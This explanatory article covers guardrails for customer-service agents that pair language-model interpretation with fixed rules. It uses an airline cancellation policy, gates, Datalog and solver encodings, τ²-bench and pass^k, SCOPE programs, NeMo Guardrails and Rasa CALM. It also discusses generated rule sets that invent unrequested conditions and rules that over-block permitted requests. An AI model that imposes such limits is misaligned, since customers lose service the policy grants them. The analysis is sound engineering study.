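# Guardrails for conversational agents that combine fixed rules with language-model interpretation

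## What a rule-governed conversational agent consists of

A conversational agent is software that talks with users in ordinary language and may act for them through tools, which are functions that read or change data in another system. Companies use such agents in customer-service chats and phone calls, and some mental-health services offer them too. Most recent agents rely on a large language model to work out what a user wants. This is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. A language model can handle nearly any phrasing, but it can also respond differently to the same request, which is a problem for an organisation whose rules about refunds or emergencies must hold every time.

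A rule-governed agent uses a language model to interpret what people write and fixed rules to decide what may happen next. A fixed rule is a condition in code or logic that always gives the same result for the same facts. Some of those facts come from the organisation's records. Others exist only in the conversation, so the rule has to rely on the model's interpretation of them. A guardrail is any constraint on an agent's words or actions that is applied outside the model's training.

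### A cancellation request, step by step

Take an airline agent that a customer asks to cancel a booking. The agent works under a policy document, meaning the organisation's written instructions on what it may and must do. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published such a document for a fictional airline. It tells the agent to obtain the customer's user id, the reservation id and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand over to a human. Otherwise it may cancel when at least one of these conditions holds:

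- the customer made the booking "within the last 24 hrs";
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- "it is a business flight";
- the customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

Under another passage of the policy, the insurance covers "health or weather reasons". *ReIn* (2026) reproduces an older wording of the cancellation rules, which is organized by cabin class instead of as a list of conditions but permits the same cancellations. Even the newer wording is ambiguous in places. Cao (2026) observes in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that "business flight" could mean a ticket that the customer bought in business class or one that the customer upgraded later.

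Now suppose the customer writes, "I've come down with flu and can't fly on Friday, please cancel my trip." The customer booked the trip three days ago, in economy and with insurance, and the flight is running as planned.

The message first goes to the interpretation layer, where a language model turns free text into a short series of structured instructions, called commands, that the rules can use. Here, one command starts the cancellation flow, a sequence of steps and branches that a developer has written for this task. Another sets the reason to illness by filling a slot, a named piece of information that the task needs. (The policy lists only "change of plan", "airline cancelled flight" and "other reasons", so the developer needs a finer slot to record illness separately.) The flow then prompts the customer for the missing user id and reservation id, and the customer's answer also goes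 through the interpretation layer.

Once the flow has both ids, it makes a tool call, a structured request to read or change data in another system. Here the call fetches the reservation. The airline's records include the booking time, the cabin, the purchase of insurance and the status of the flight. Conditions that can be settled from such records and the arguments of the tool call are state-decidable. Whether the insurance covers the customer's reason is a dialogue-dependent condition, because the records don't mention the customer's flu and someone or something has to interpret what the customer said. The decision in this case depends on that interpretation. If the customer had written "my plans have changed", the rules would have forbidden the cancellation, even with the same records.

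The policy also requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the booking database. Its bracketed examples of such actions omit cancellation, although cancellation does update the database. After the customer says "yes", the agent makes a second tool call, which cancels the reservation. A developer can guard this call with a gate, a fixed check that allows or rejects a tool call before it runs. Finally, the agent replies to the customer with either a template that the developer wrote in advance or new text from the model.

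A misreading is a wrong interpretation of what the user said, meant or agreed to, and it can cause a correct rule to give the wrong result. If the interpretation layer classifies the flu as a change of plans, the rule refuses a cancellation that the policy permits, which is a case of over-blocking. If it classifies a change of plans as illness, the rule allows a forbidden cancellation. Voice agents can also mishear the words before they interpret them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement identifies the identity check as the bottleneck in tests of voice agents, because once an agent mishears a name or an email address, every later step fails.

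The agent that Barres and colleagues tested is simpler and has no flow. Its language model receives the entire policy as text and on each turn either writes to the customer or makes a tool call. The same model therefore interprets the request, applies the policy and acts. The airline's software does not catch the model's mistakes. The agent calls the airline's system through an API, which will cancel any reservation that exists. As the policy states, "the API does not check that cancellation rules are met".

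### The older design

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the industry's standard way of building these agents before language models took over interpretation, from the perspective of a company that sold this technology. A classifier assigned each message to one intent, a label from a fixed list, and extracted details such as places and times to fill slots. "I need a taxi to the station" became the intent to book a taxi, with "station" as the destination. The dialogue manager then checked which slots were still empty and used rules or a trained model to choose the next question or action. The agent replied with prewritten sentences.

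Such an agent was predictable because everything it could understand, do or say was on a list that someone had written. The classifier could err only by picking the wrong item, so the agent could never make up a refund offer. According to *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), this approach gave developers tight control over the dialogue but was rigid and required a lot of manual work.

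The rigidity came largely from the list of intents, which described the company's tasks rather than the situations customers write about. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet", which might call for blocking a card, replacing it, or something else. The classifier also looked at each message on its own, so a bare "yes" received the same label whatever question came before it, and the dialogue manager then had to work out what the customer had agreed to. Once there were several hundred intents, developers could no longer remember the distinctions between them, and adding a new one could change how the classifier labelled old messages and break conversations that had worked before.

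A language model removes most of this. It reads the whole conversation, needs no labelled examples for each intent, and can return several instructions from one message. In Rasa's CALM, built by Bocklisch and colleagues, the model only translates messages into commands, and flows still run as ordinary code. In the agent that Barres and colleagues tested, the model also replaces the dialogue manager. People call both systems "LLM chatbots", but CALM still guarantees that no step in a procedure is skipped, while the other agent gives up that guarantee to handle requests that no developer foresaw.

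### Where a constraint can sit

An organisation can put the 24-hour rule in the model's training, in the prompt, in a flow that controls the conversation, or in a check around a model that controls the conversation. Only the flow and the check can make it a fixed rule.

Training changes the model by rewarding some kinds of response and discouraging others until it tends to behave as developers want, for instance by declining to help with violence. Rebedea and colleagues call the results "embedded rails" and note that whoever deploys the model cannot easily change them afterwards, and that each one requires a large set of responses that people have rated. Training therefore suits broad standards of conduct much better than one airline's cancellation terms. Even if training creates a strong tendency, it provides no mechanism to stop the model when that tendency fails.

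The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the conversation. Barres and colleagues paste the airline policy into it below an instruction to "always follow the policy". An employee can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and a capable model will follow a clear one most of the time, but nothing forces it to. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, attribute this problem to the fact that the model is supposed to apply a policy written in prose, while the tool carries out any well-formed call. Adding emphasis to an instruction, such as the three exclamation marks after one in the same benchmark's retail policy, doesn't make it more binding.

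In a flow, by contrast, code controls the course of the conversation and uses the model only to interpret what the customer says. If the cancellation flow checks the booking time before it cancels, neither the customer's wording nor a model error can make it skip the check. The model can still start the wrong flow or fill a slot with the wrong value. Some toolkits apply fixed rules to only part of the conversation. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the developer's flow determines the next step when one matches the user's message, and the language model generates the next step when none does.

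A check around the model examines the actions the model tries to take and leaves the conversation to the model. Reddy and colleagues define their gates as functions that take the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and return "allow" or "reject". Such a gate is a fixed rule, but it controls less than a flow does, because it can block a cancellation but cannot make the agent ask the right question beforehand or report truthfully afterwards.

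Instead of a fixed rule, a developer can use a verifier, a second language-model call that judges whether a proposed action complies with the policy. Unlike a gate that reads only records, a verifier can consider what the customer said, but it may judge the same case differently on another day. The safety checks that come with NeMo Guardrails also work by putting a question to a language model. The word "guardrail" can refer to either kind of check, so when assessing a product it matters whether code or a model makes the decision, and which facts the decision is based on.

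These options can be combined. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on their toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommend using it with a well-trained model. A sensible airline would likewise combine a model trained to behave well, a prompt that explains the policy so that the agent can explain it to customers, and code that controls access to the function that cancels bookings.

### τ²-bench: a simulated customer and a real database check

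The airline policy comes from τ²-bench, a test suite. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, developed it with academic colleagues as the successor to its 2024 τ-bench. Each task is a conversation between the agent under test and a simulated customer, played by another language model with a script. The script gives the reason for the call, what the customer knows and does not know, and how to react. In one airline task, the customer wants to rebook a flight for two people and will pay up to $500. If the price is higher, the customer drops the second passenger.

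The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read data and six that write it. The retail part follows the same pattern. In the telecom part, the simulated customer also has tools and must, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent asks.

The suite is useful for studying rules because of how it scores conversations. When a conversation ends, the program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Depending on the task, it may also check whether the agent passed on certain information or met goals stated in plain language. An agent that cancels the wrong booking gets no credit, even if its replies were polite and confident. When the policy forbids a requested cancellation, the correct final database usually still contains the booking, so the suite tests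 whether agents refuse requests correctly as well as whether they carry them out correctly.

The scores should be interpreted with some care, partly because the simulated customer makes errors. Barres and colleagues had people annotate 100 airline conversations and found customer errors in 47, including 13 where the error made the task impossible to complete. The scoring also assumes that the policy determines one right outcome for each task, but Cao's audit found seven airline tasks where it does not, and where agents lost points for defensible readings. Sierra's τ³-bench, released in March 2026, added tests for voice and large document collections and corrected many of the older tasks. By Cao's count, it changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks and left the policy as it was, so the cancellation conditions above are still current.

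Fifty tasks is also a small number. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, an independent implementation of the suite, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an airline score of 58% from one attempt per task, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The official leaderboard had 62.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5 is now an old model, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry marks the suite as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. The suite is still useful as a worked example of a policy, a set of permissive tools and a test of what the agent actually did.

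### Reliability over repeated attempts: pass^k

Consistency matters a great deal in customer service, but a single success rate does not show whether an agent treats the same request the same way each time. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure this. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

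To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only successes. If the agent's true chance on the task is p and the attempts are independent, any given group consists entirely of successes with probability p^k, so the estimate is right on average.

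If the airline agent handles one cancellation task correctly in three attempts out of four, pass^1 is 3/4, or 0.75. The four attempts form six possible pairs, three of which contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. The only group of four includes the failure, so pass^4 is 0. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would have given 0.32, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average because it treats the observed success rate as the true one. When k equals n, the proper estimate for a single task can only be 0 or 1, so it is informative only as an average over many tasks.

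Pass^k can distinguish agents that score the same at k = 1. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. At k = 4, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores about 6%. An operator can work with the first agent by sending the tasks it never solves to human staff, but can't divide the work this way with the second, because it may fail on any task.

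Reddy and colleagues got a result between these extremes when they ran gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks with the policy in its prompt and no gates. Its pass^1 was 29.6%, pass^2 was 16.8% and pass^5 was 8.0%, so it completed four of the 50 tasks on every attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been about 0.2%. The model could therefore do a few tasks dependably, but on many more the outcome changed from run to run under the same policy.

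## Turning a written policy into executable rules

When the airline policy sits only in a model's prompt, the outcome of a request depends partly on chance. Code removes that chance, but only for the parts of the policy that somebody has coded correctly. The work has five steps: split the document into single requirements, identify the facts each one needs, choose a form for each requirement, translate it into that form, and check the result against the original. Language models can now do much of the translating, but people still have to do a good deal of the checking.

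### Splitting the document

A policy written for staff mixes rules with permissions, explanations and advice. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, extracted 43 requirements by hand from the 167 lines of the airline policy: five that apply to every action, 13 on booking, 13 on changing a booking, five on cancelling, and seven on refunds and compensation. They left out sentences that only give information, such as the one on how many days a refund takes, and the two reminders that the API does not check the rules.

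How finely to split a policy depends on the purpose. Kang and colleagues count the four grounds for cancelling as one requirement, as most readers would. Separating them is better for code, because three can be checked from the airline's records alone, while the fourth also depends on the customer's reason for cancelling. It helps to keep splitting until each piece depends on one kind of fact.

A language model can make the first pass at writing the rules. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that starts from the policy document and a description of the agent's tools. For each tool, the model collects the passages that restrict its use and splits them into separate items. It stores the exact source text with each item so that a reviewer can trace where the item came from. It also writes example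 requests that comply with or violate each item. For the cancellation tool, one complying example is a request to cancel an economy booking made 18 hours ago, and one violating example is a request to cancel an uninsured economy booking made 36 hours ago.

To test this step, Zwerdling and colleagues mapped the policy onto the airline's 14 tools by hand and compared the models' selections with their own. Of the passages GPT-4o selected, 88% were right, but it found only 77% of those it should have found. The other models found between 55% and 83%. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the end of the document, GPT-4o's combined score for accuracy and completeness fell from 0.80 to 0.65. These are old models, and current ones would probably miss less. It is still better to tune this step to include too much, because a reviewer can easily delete a passage that doesn't belong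 but may never notice one that is missing.

### Sorting requirements by the facts they need

The facts that a requirement depends on limit the forms it can take. The airline's requirements fall into four groups.

| Group | Airline examples | Facts needed | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-decidable | At most five passengers per booking; no cancellation after the customer has flown part of the trip | The call's arguments and the airline's records | A gate |
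| Dependent on the order of actions | One tool call at a time; a certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the booking | A log of what the agent has done | A gate that reads the log, or a flow |
| Dialogue-dependent | An explicit "yes" before a change; no checked bags that the customer didn't ask for | An interpretation of what the customer said | A fixed rule about a value that a model supplies, or a verifier |
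| Open to judgement | No subjective recommendations | A standard that the policy does not define | The prompt, a verifier or a human |

Fixed rules can fully capture requirements that can be checked from the system's records or that concern the order of actions, as long as the records are correct and the log is complete. They can only partly capture requirements that depend on the dialogue, because a language model has to supply the value that the rule checks.

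Kang and colleagues sort the 43 requirements by a different test, whether a check could decide from the tool call's arguments alone. They find that 29 requirements, about two-thirds, need something more. Code can still enforce some of these. By the paper's own labels, ten of the 29 need only information that a tool can look up, such as the customer's membership level, and a gate with access to the database can look it up too. Adding the 14 that need only arguments gives 24 state-decidable requirements, or 56%. Kang and colleagues label the other 19 as needing the dialogue, although code could check at least one of them, the limit of one tool call at a time, from a log. Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, they label the ban on compensation "for any other reason" as decidable from the arguments, even though the customer's reason for complaining comes up in the conversation.

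The sorting also shows where a misreading can do harm. If a customer has no insurance, no reason will make an otherwise forbidden cancellation acceptable, so the code doesn't need to consult the reason. It doesn't need the reason for a customer who booked this morning either. If the code checks the records first, the model's interpretation affects eligibility only for insured customers outside business class who booked more than a day ago and have not yet flown, and whose flight the airline has not cancelled. If a developer gives the model the entire requirement instead, its mistakes could affect any customer.

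The policy's owner can sometimes reduce the number of rules that require judgement. For example, the airline's agents must confirm the facts before they offer compensation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) turned this largely into a lookup that checks whether the records show a delayed or cancelled flight with the right number and date. This loses some of the original meaning, since a customer might have a fair complaint about a delay that the records don't show. The developer should ask the airline to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

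### One cancellation rule, written three ways

The agent must not cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown. Otherwise, it needs only one of four grounds to cancel: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the flight is a business flight, or insurance covers the reason.

As a check in Python, a common programming language, the rule might look like this:

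```python
def may_cancel(booking, now, reason):
    if any(flight.flown for flight in booking.flights):
        return False
    return (
        now - booking.made_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
        or any(flight.cancelled for flight in booking.flights)
        or booking.cabin == "business"
        or (booking.insured and reason in {"health", "weather"})
    )
```

The function takes the booking, the current time and the customer's reason, and returns `True` or `False`. Python evaluates the conditions joined by `or` from top to bottom and stops at the first true one, so it checks the reason last. The reason is the only input that depends on a model's interpretation.

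Writing the code forces choices that the policy leaves open. If the airline has cancelled one of two flights, `any` lets the customer cancel the whole trip, while `all` would not. The business-class test checks the current cabin, so it accepts a customer who upgraded later, which is one reading of the ambiguity Cao pointed out. The function also returns `False` both for a customer who has flown one leg and for one who has no valid ground, although the policy is to transfer the first to a human and refuse the second. Developers can make these choices without noticing, so it is better to list them and ask the policy's owner to decide.

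Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases, and enforce them with a system called FORGE. Here is the cancellation rule in a simplified version of their notation:

```
Eligible(b) :- BookedWithin24h(b).
Eligible(b) :- CancelledByAirline(b).
Eligible(b) :- BusinessCabin(b).
Eligible(b) :- Insured(b), CoveredReason(b).

Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, b), Flown(b).
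Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, b), not Eligible(b).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The letters stand for whatever action and booking the program is checking. The fourth line means that booking b is eligible if b is insured and the reason is covered. Rules with the same left-hand side are alternatives, so a booking is eligible if it satisfies any one of the first four lines. The last line denies any action that cancels a booking the program cannot show to be eligible.

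That last line relies on Datalog treating anything that does not follow from the facts and rules as false. If the booking time is missing from the facts, the program cannot conclude that the customer booked within 24 hours, so it denies the cancellation unless another ground applies. This can block a cancellation that the policy allows. Missing data can also let a forbidden cancellation through. Without the flight history, the program cannot conclude that the customer has flown, so the rule about flown trips does not block the cancellation. Palumbo and colleagues guard against these errors by also denying any cancellation until the agent has fetched the booking's details.

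### Defaults and conflicts

A set of rules must specify what happens when no rule covers an action and when rules conflict. FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. If at least one rule allows the action and none denies it, the action runs. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the operator has chosen.

If the default is "allow", a forgotten restriction has no effect, and if it is "deny", a forgotten permission leads to over-blocking. Mixing the two is reasonable. An airline might let its agent use any read-only tool but require explicit permission for each tool that changes something. A forgotten restriction then does little harm, except where the data is private, and customers or staff will probably complain about a forgotten permission, so someone can correct it.

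Letting denials override permissions works well when a business-class customer asks to cancel after flying the outbound leg. The cabin would normally allow cancellation, but the policy is clearly meant to refuse it once a leg has been flown. Giving denials priority causes trouble when a permission is meant as an exception. The airline forbids changes to the flights of a basic-economy booking but lets any customer change cabin while keeping the same flights, and both changes go through the same tool. If a developer writes "deny this tool for basic economy", no allow rule can help a customer who only wants an upgrade. The exception has to be written into the denial itself, as Palumbo and colleagues do by denying the call only when the flights are changing.

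The notation itself can carry a default that a developer doesn't notice. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, express the airline policy as logical statements and check each tool call with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. If the statement "this cancellation is allowed" can be true alongside the policy and the known facts, the call goes ahead. One of their early versions contained this rule:

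booked within 24 hours → allowed

The arrow means "if … then". For a customer who booked three days ago, the rule implies nothing, so "allowed" can still be true and the solver lets the cancellation through. The policy's authors meant that late cancellations are forbidden unless another ground applies, as any employee would understand, but the formula doesn't contain that half of the meaning. The full rule needs a two-way arrow, "if and only if":

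allowed ↔ not flown and (booked within 24 hours, or cancelled by the airline, or business, or insured with a covered reason)

One-way rules are enough in the Datalog version above because Datalog treats a booking as ineligible unless a rule makes it eligible. In a solver, the booking's eligibility stays undetermined unless a statement settles it. Anyone who translates a policy from one notation to the other, or asks a model to do so, has to account for this difference.

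### Letting a language model write the rules

Since a policy can run to many pages and change often, several groups have tried to automate its translation into code. In ToolGuard, ordinary software first generates a skeleton from the formal description of the tools, with definitions of all the data and an empty check for each tool. For the airline, the skeleton is more than 800 lines long. A language model then turns the complying and violating examples from the splitting step into tests and fills in the checks. If the code contains a type error or fails a test, the model receives the error and tries again, until everything passes or it runs out of attempts. An expert can correct the list of requirements and review the finished code.

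Zwerdling and colleagues then ran the code against 61 handwritten tests. The best model, GPT-4.1, produced checks that passed 82% of the tests on average when given a hand-made list of requirements, and 75% when given an automatically generated one. Most of the failures therefore came from writing the code, and errors in splitting the document added to them. Many of the failures were permitted requests that did not get through, which the researchers attributed to invented code that stopped the check from finishing. A later section covers how ToolGuard performs in live conversations. ToolGuard is also used in a product. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates the checks in one mode and reuses them in another.

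The loop of tests and repairs derives both the tests and the code from one reading of the policy, a weakness that better models will reduce but not remove. If the model takes "within 24 hours of booking" to mean 24 hours before departure, it may write a test and code that both contain this error, and the code will pass. *interwhen* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the model generates a separate check for each rule and a map of the situations in which each check should run. The model can also write a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, along with a proof that the check satisfies the specification. (*LEANGUARD* (2026) also expresses an agent's policy in Lean.) The proof rules out mismatches between the specification and the code, but the same model writes the specification, so a check based on a misread policy can still pass.

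Winston and colleagues took four attempts to produce their logical statements. They first prompted a model to write all of them directly, but the output was full of syntax errors and undefined symbols. They then had the model repair its output using the solver's error messages, which produced 50 to 60 lines of valid logic but left out many essential restrictions. A commercial tool from Amazon next generated about 600 lines, which a language model acting as judge estimated covered 95% of the policy. This version contained the one-way rule on cancellation. Finally, they added their own instructions for the tool and corrected its output by hand, defining missing variables, converting times, and running the benchmark to find rules that were too permissive.

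The last of these corrections means that the final rules were partly fitted to the tasks on which the researchers then tested them, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the rules work. The progression is still informative. Each improvement removed errors that software can detect, such as syntax errors, which stop the program. The remaining errors were harder to see because a missing restriction produces no error message.

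### SCOPE: small questions joined by code

ToolGuard and the solver work best when records are enough to check compliance. For policies that depend on what people said, *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a language model to build a program from three kinds of parts: predicates, extractors and Python code. A predicate is a narrow question with a fixed set of answers, which a small, inexpensive model answers. An extractor is an ordinary function that finds or computes something exactly, such as the agent's last reply or the number of words in a message. The Python code selects which questions to ask about which text and turns the answers into a verdict.

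One of their customer support policies requires the agent to hand over to a human when, and only when, the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A program for judging this has two predicates. The first receives the whole conversation and the question of whether any request came up at least three times without being resolved. The second receives only the agent's final reply and the question of whether it connects the customer with a human. The code reports that the agent acted correctly if the two answers match.

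The search for such a program starts with the entire policy as a single question. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the program on a few dozen to about a hundred human-labelled examples, traces each error to a question or to the code, and revises the program. It must base every revision on a clause of the policy, not just on a phrase in one of the examples.

Then it looks for counterexamples, new cases on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. One search checks the whole program for clauses it omits or combines wrongly, and another checks each question for drift from the clause it encodes. A separate call to the strong model labels each new case without seeing the intended answer, and the method adds the case to the examples only if that label matches the intended answer. After at most eight rounds, the method returns the program that did best on the human-labelled examples.

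A program can drift from the written policy through a change that looks like a harmless paraphrase and that a reviewer could easily approve. Under the support policy, a message does not count as a repetition if it adds "new information that changes the situation". An intermediate program narrowed this to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs. In one counterexample, a customer asks for a refund because a blender never arrived. The customer then reports that, according to the tracking page, someone at the address signed for the parcel, and asks for the refund twice more. This news turns a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so under the policy the message that contains it doesn't count, and the agent was right not to hand over. The program counted three repetitions and marked the agent wrong.

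Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. One is the support policy, called Escalation. The others are auditing an automated critic of fitness messages (Coaching), checking whether a research agent's plan is valid (Plan), and finding which tiles on a financial dashboard a user is referring to (Tile-match). The scores below are the share of correct answers, except in Tile-match, where an answer can contain several tiles and the score measures the overlap between the chosen and the correct tiles.

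| Task | Test cases | Whole policy in one prompt, GPT-5.4 nano | SCOPE program, GPT-5.4 nano | Whole policy in one prompt, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 71 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Escalation | 286 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Plan | 81 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Tile-match | 124 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Splitting the policy this way closes most of the performance gap between a very small model and a much larger one. SCOPE had the best score, or tied for it, in 10 of the 12 combinations of three small models and four tasks. AFlow, an older method that also searches for programs made of several model calls, won the other two, both on Escalation. The counterexamples raised scores by four to six percentage points on three tasks and made no difference on Escalation. Several of these test sets are small, so gaps of a few points don't mean much.

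For a guardrail, the results on consistency may matter more. Mazza and Levi ran the Tile-match program, which they had found with GPT-5.4 nano, five times on each of two open-weight models, and between 5% and 7% of the answers changed at least once. With the whole policy in one prompt, 37% of GPT-5.5's answers changed and 26% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When a program's verdict is wrong, a developer can also see which question received the wrong answer. The programs cost an estimated 9 to 47 times less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding the price of their very short outputs.

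In all four tasks, the program judges a finished text, so the tasks don't test whether it could stop a tool call in time or how an agent would respond to being stopped. The method also relies only on human labels and the strong model's reading to determine what the policy means. A single model produces both labels on each counterexample and can misread a clause the same way twice.

### Coverage and faithfulness

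However the rules were produced, someone has to compare them with the policy in both directions. Palumbo and colleagues, who also use a language model to translate policies into Datalog, distinguish coverage, which is whether every requirement has at least one rule, from faithfulness, which is whether every rule has a source in the policy. Software can help by searching for rules that contradict each other or never make a difference, but these searches compare the rules only with each other, not with the policy.

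Kang and colleagues compared their system's checklists with the airline policy by hand. The system gives a verifier a checklist for each tool. A language model had generated the 48 checklist items from the policy, and a second pass by a model had checked them for mistakes. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklists expressed 34 exactly and eight partly. They omitted the rule that a customer who has flown part of a trip can no longer change cabin. Two of the 48 items had no basis in the policy. One required the agent to check that the booking belonged to the customer. The other required the agent to tell customers how long refunds take before acting, though the policy includes this only as information. The checklists also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of the four in the policy.

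An invented rule may be worth keeping. Many airlines would want their agent to check who owns a booking, and the review may have found a gap in the policy. But the airline should make that decision knowingly, since each extra condition turns away some customers whom the written policy would have helped. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), generated workflows can also reproduce mistakes in the policy itself, which is another reason for the policy's owner, as well as a developer, to review them.

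A rule can also be weaker than the policy requirement it encodes. The policy requires a "yes" before each change, but the rules that Palumbo and colleagues published accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different booking, so a "yes" to one change can satisfy the check for another. The rules also omit the policy's limit of one tool call at a time. In the researchers' tests, agents made several calls at once in about a third of the turns that used tools, whether or not the rules were enforced.

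The one-way cancellation rule is harder to catch because both questions seem to have good answers. The 24-hour requirement had a rule, and the rule had a source. A pair of test cases on either side of the limit exposes the error, such as an uninsured economy customer who booked 23 hours ago and another who booked 25 hours ago. A person should write such cases for every condition in every rule and work out the expected answers from the policy, without looking at the code. For a policy like the airline's, this would probably take a few days. The cases can be reused whenever someone edits the policy or regenerates the rules.

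Exact enforcement cannot make up for skipping this, because the program applies only the coded rules, not the policy itself. FORGE guarantees that an action will not run if a rule denies it, provided that the system intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. If the rule about changing cabin is missing, the guarantee still holds, but the gate allows every cabin change. If the code contains the wrong number of free bags, every gold member in business class who brings a fourth bag will be wrongly charged for it. A model that reads the policy each time would at least get some of these cases right, so it makes sense to keep the full policy in the agent's prompt even when code enforces most of it, as Palumbo and colleagues did in their customer-service tests. The agent may then decline a forbidden change that the rules would allow, but it cannot carry out a permitted action that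 a rule wrongly denies.

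## Translating a user's message into commands for fixed flows

Code can check whether a customer has enough money for a transfer, but it can't act on "Actually I meant $45" until something turns that sentence into a new value for the amount. In the older design, a classifier did this by picking an intent from a fixed list. NeMo Guardrails and Rasa's CALM both use a language model instead. The two differ in how freely the model may answer and in what decides the next step when no flow fits the request.

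### NeMo Guardrails: a paraphrase that may match a flow

In NeMo Guardrails, the model rewrites each message as a canonical form, a short plain-English phrase for what the user means. "Hi", "Hello" and "Wassup?" all become `express greeting`. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, part of the toolkit's current documentation, compares canonical forms to intents, except that the model can also produce forms the developer didn't list.

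Developers write the forms and flows in Colang, a language that Rebedea and colleagues designed as a mix of English and Python. A bank's flow for lost cards might look like this:

```
define user report lost card
  "I lost my card"
  "My card has been stolen"

define bot confirm card blocked
  "I have blocked your card."

define flow lost card
  user report lost card
  $blocked = execute block_card
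  if $blocked
    bot confirm card blocked
  else
    bot inform card not blocked
```

The first block gives example messages for one canonical form, and the second gives the wording of one reply. The flow connects them. When a customer reports a lost card, the flow runs the program that blocks cards and picks a reply based on the result.

Suppose a customer writes, "Someone's nicked my card." The toolkit deals with the message in three steps:

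1. It searches the developer's example messages for the ones most similar to the new message, up to five of them. It puts these in a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far, and the model answers with a canonical form, here `report lost card`.
2. It looks for a flow that matches this form. It finds one, so the flow runs `block_card` and selects the reply. If no flow had matched, the toolkit would have called the model again to propose the next step.
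3. It sends the reply. The developer has written a text for `confirm card blocked`, so the customer receives exactly that text. There is no text for `inform card not blocked`, so the model would have to write that reply in a further call.

The fixed path therefore also takes fewer model calls and less time. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a greeting with its own flow and prewritten reply takes one model call and about half a second. The question "What is the capital of France?", which has neither, takes three calls and 1.8 seconds. A developer can also combine the three calls into one.

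The flow runs only if the canonical form matches. If the model writes `report stolen wallet`, a toolkit that requires an exact match finds no flow, and the model's output determines what happens to the card. Developers can accept forms that are close in meaning, but they then have to choose how close the match must be.

When no flow matches the user's message, the model imitates the flows it has been given. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel agent has a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user asks for a flight, the model should generate a similar procedure. This is convenient for a prototype, but at an airline or a bank, the agent would be following steps that nobody has approved.

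In Colang 2.0, the newer version of the language, the developer switches this behaviour on. NVIDIA's tutorial *Dialog Rails* does so with the line `activate llm continuation`. Without that line, the model would not improvise, but the tutorial's greeting flow would respond only to the exact words "hi" and "hello", so the agent would not recognise "hello there!".

### Rasa CALM: a closed list of commands

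A CALM flow lists the information that a task needs and the actions that follow. This one shortens and adapts the money-transfer examples that Bocklisch and colleagues give:

```yaml
transfer_money:
  description: send money to another person
  steps:
    - collect: recipient
    - collect: amount
    - collect: confirmed
      ask_before_filling: true
      next:
        - if: slots.confirmed
          then: send_money
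        - else:
            - action: utter_nothing_sent
              next: "END"
    - id: send_money
      action: initiate_transfer
```

Each `collect` step fills one slot. If the customer opens with "I want to transfer $55 to John", the recipient and amount are already known, so the flow goes straight to the confirmation. With `ask_before_filling` set, a step always asks the customer for the value, even if the slot already has one. The full version of the flow also checks whether the customer has enough money and, if not, asks for another amount.

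The flow doesn't specify how customers phrase things, so the model interprets each message using the conversation, the descriptions of the flows and slots, and the question the agent has just asked. It then outputs commands, usually between one and three. For example, when an agent asks "Are you traveling in economy class?" and the customer replies "sadly", the model uses the question to set the slot to true, which a classifier that looks at one message at a time could hardly get right.

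In the 2024 design, the model could start or cancel a flow, set a slot, ask the customer to choose between flows, answer from a knowledge base, make small talk or hand over to a human. The current standard prompts in Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* let the model start or cancel a flow, set a slot, offer a choice of flows, search a knowledge base and reply, or repeat the last message. Off-topic remarks now go to the search command.

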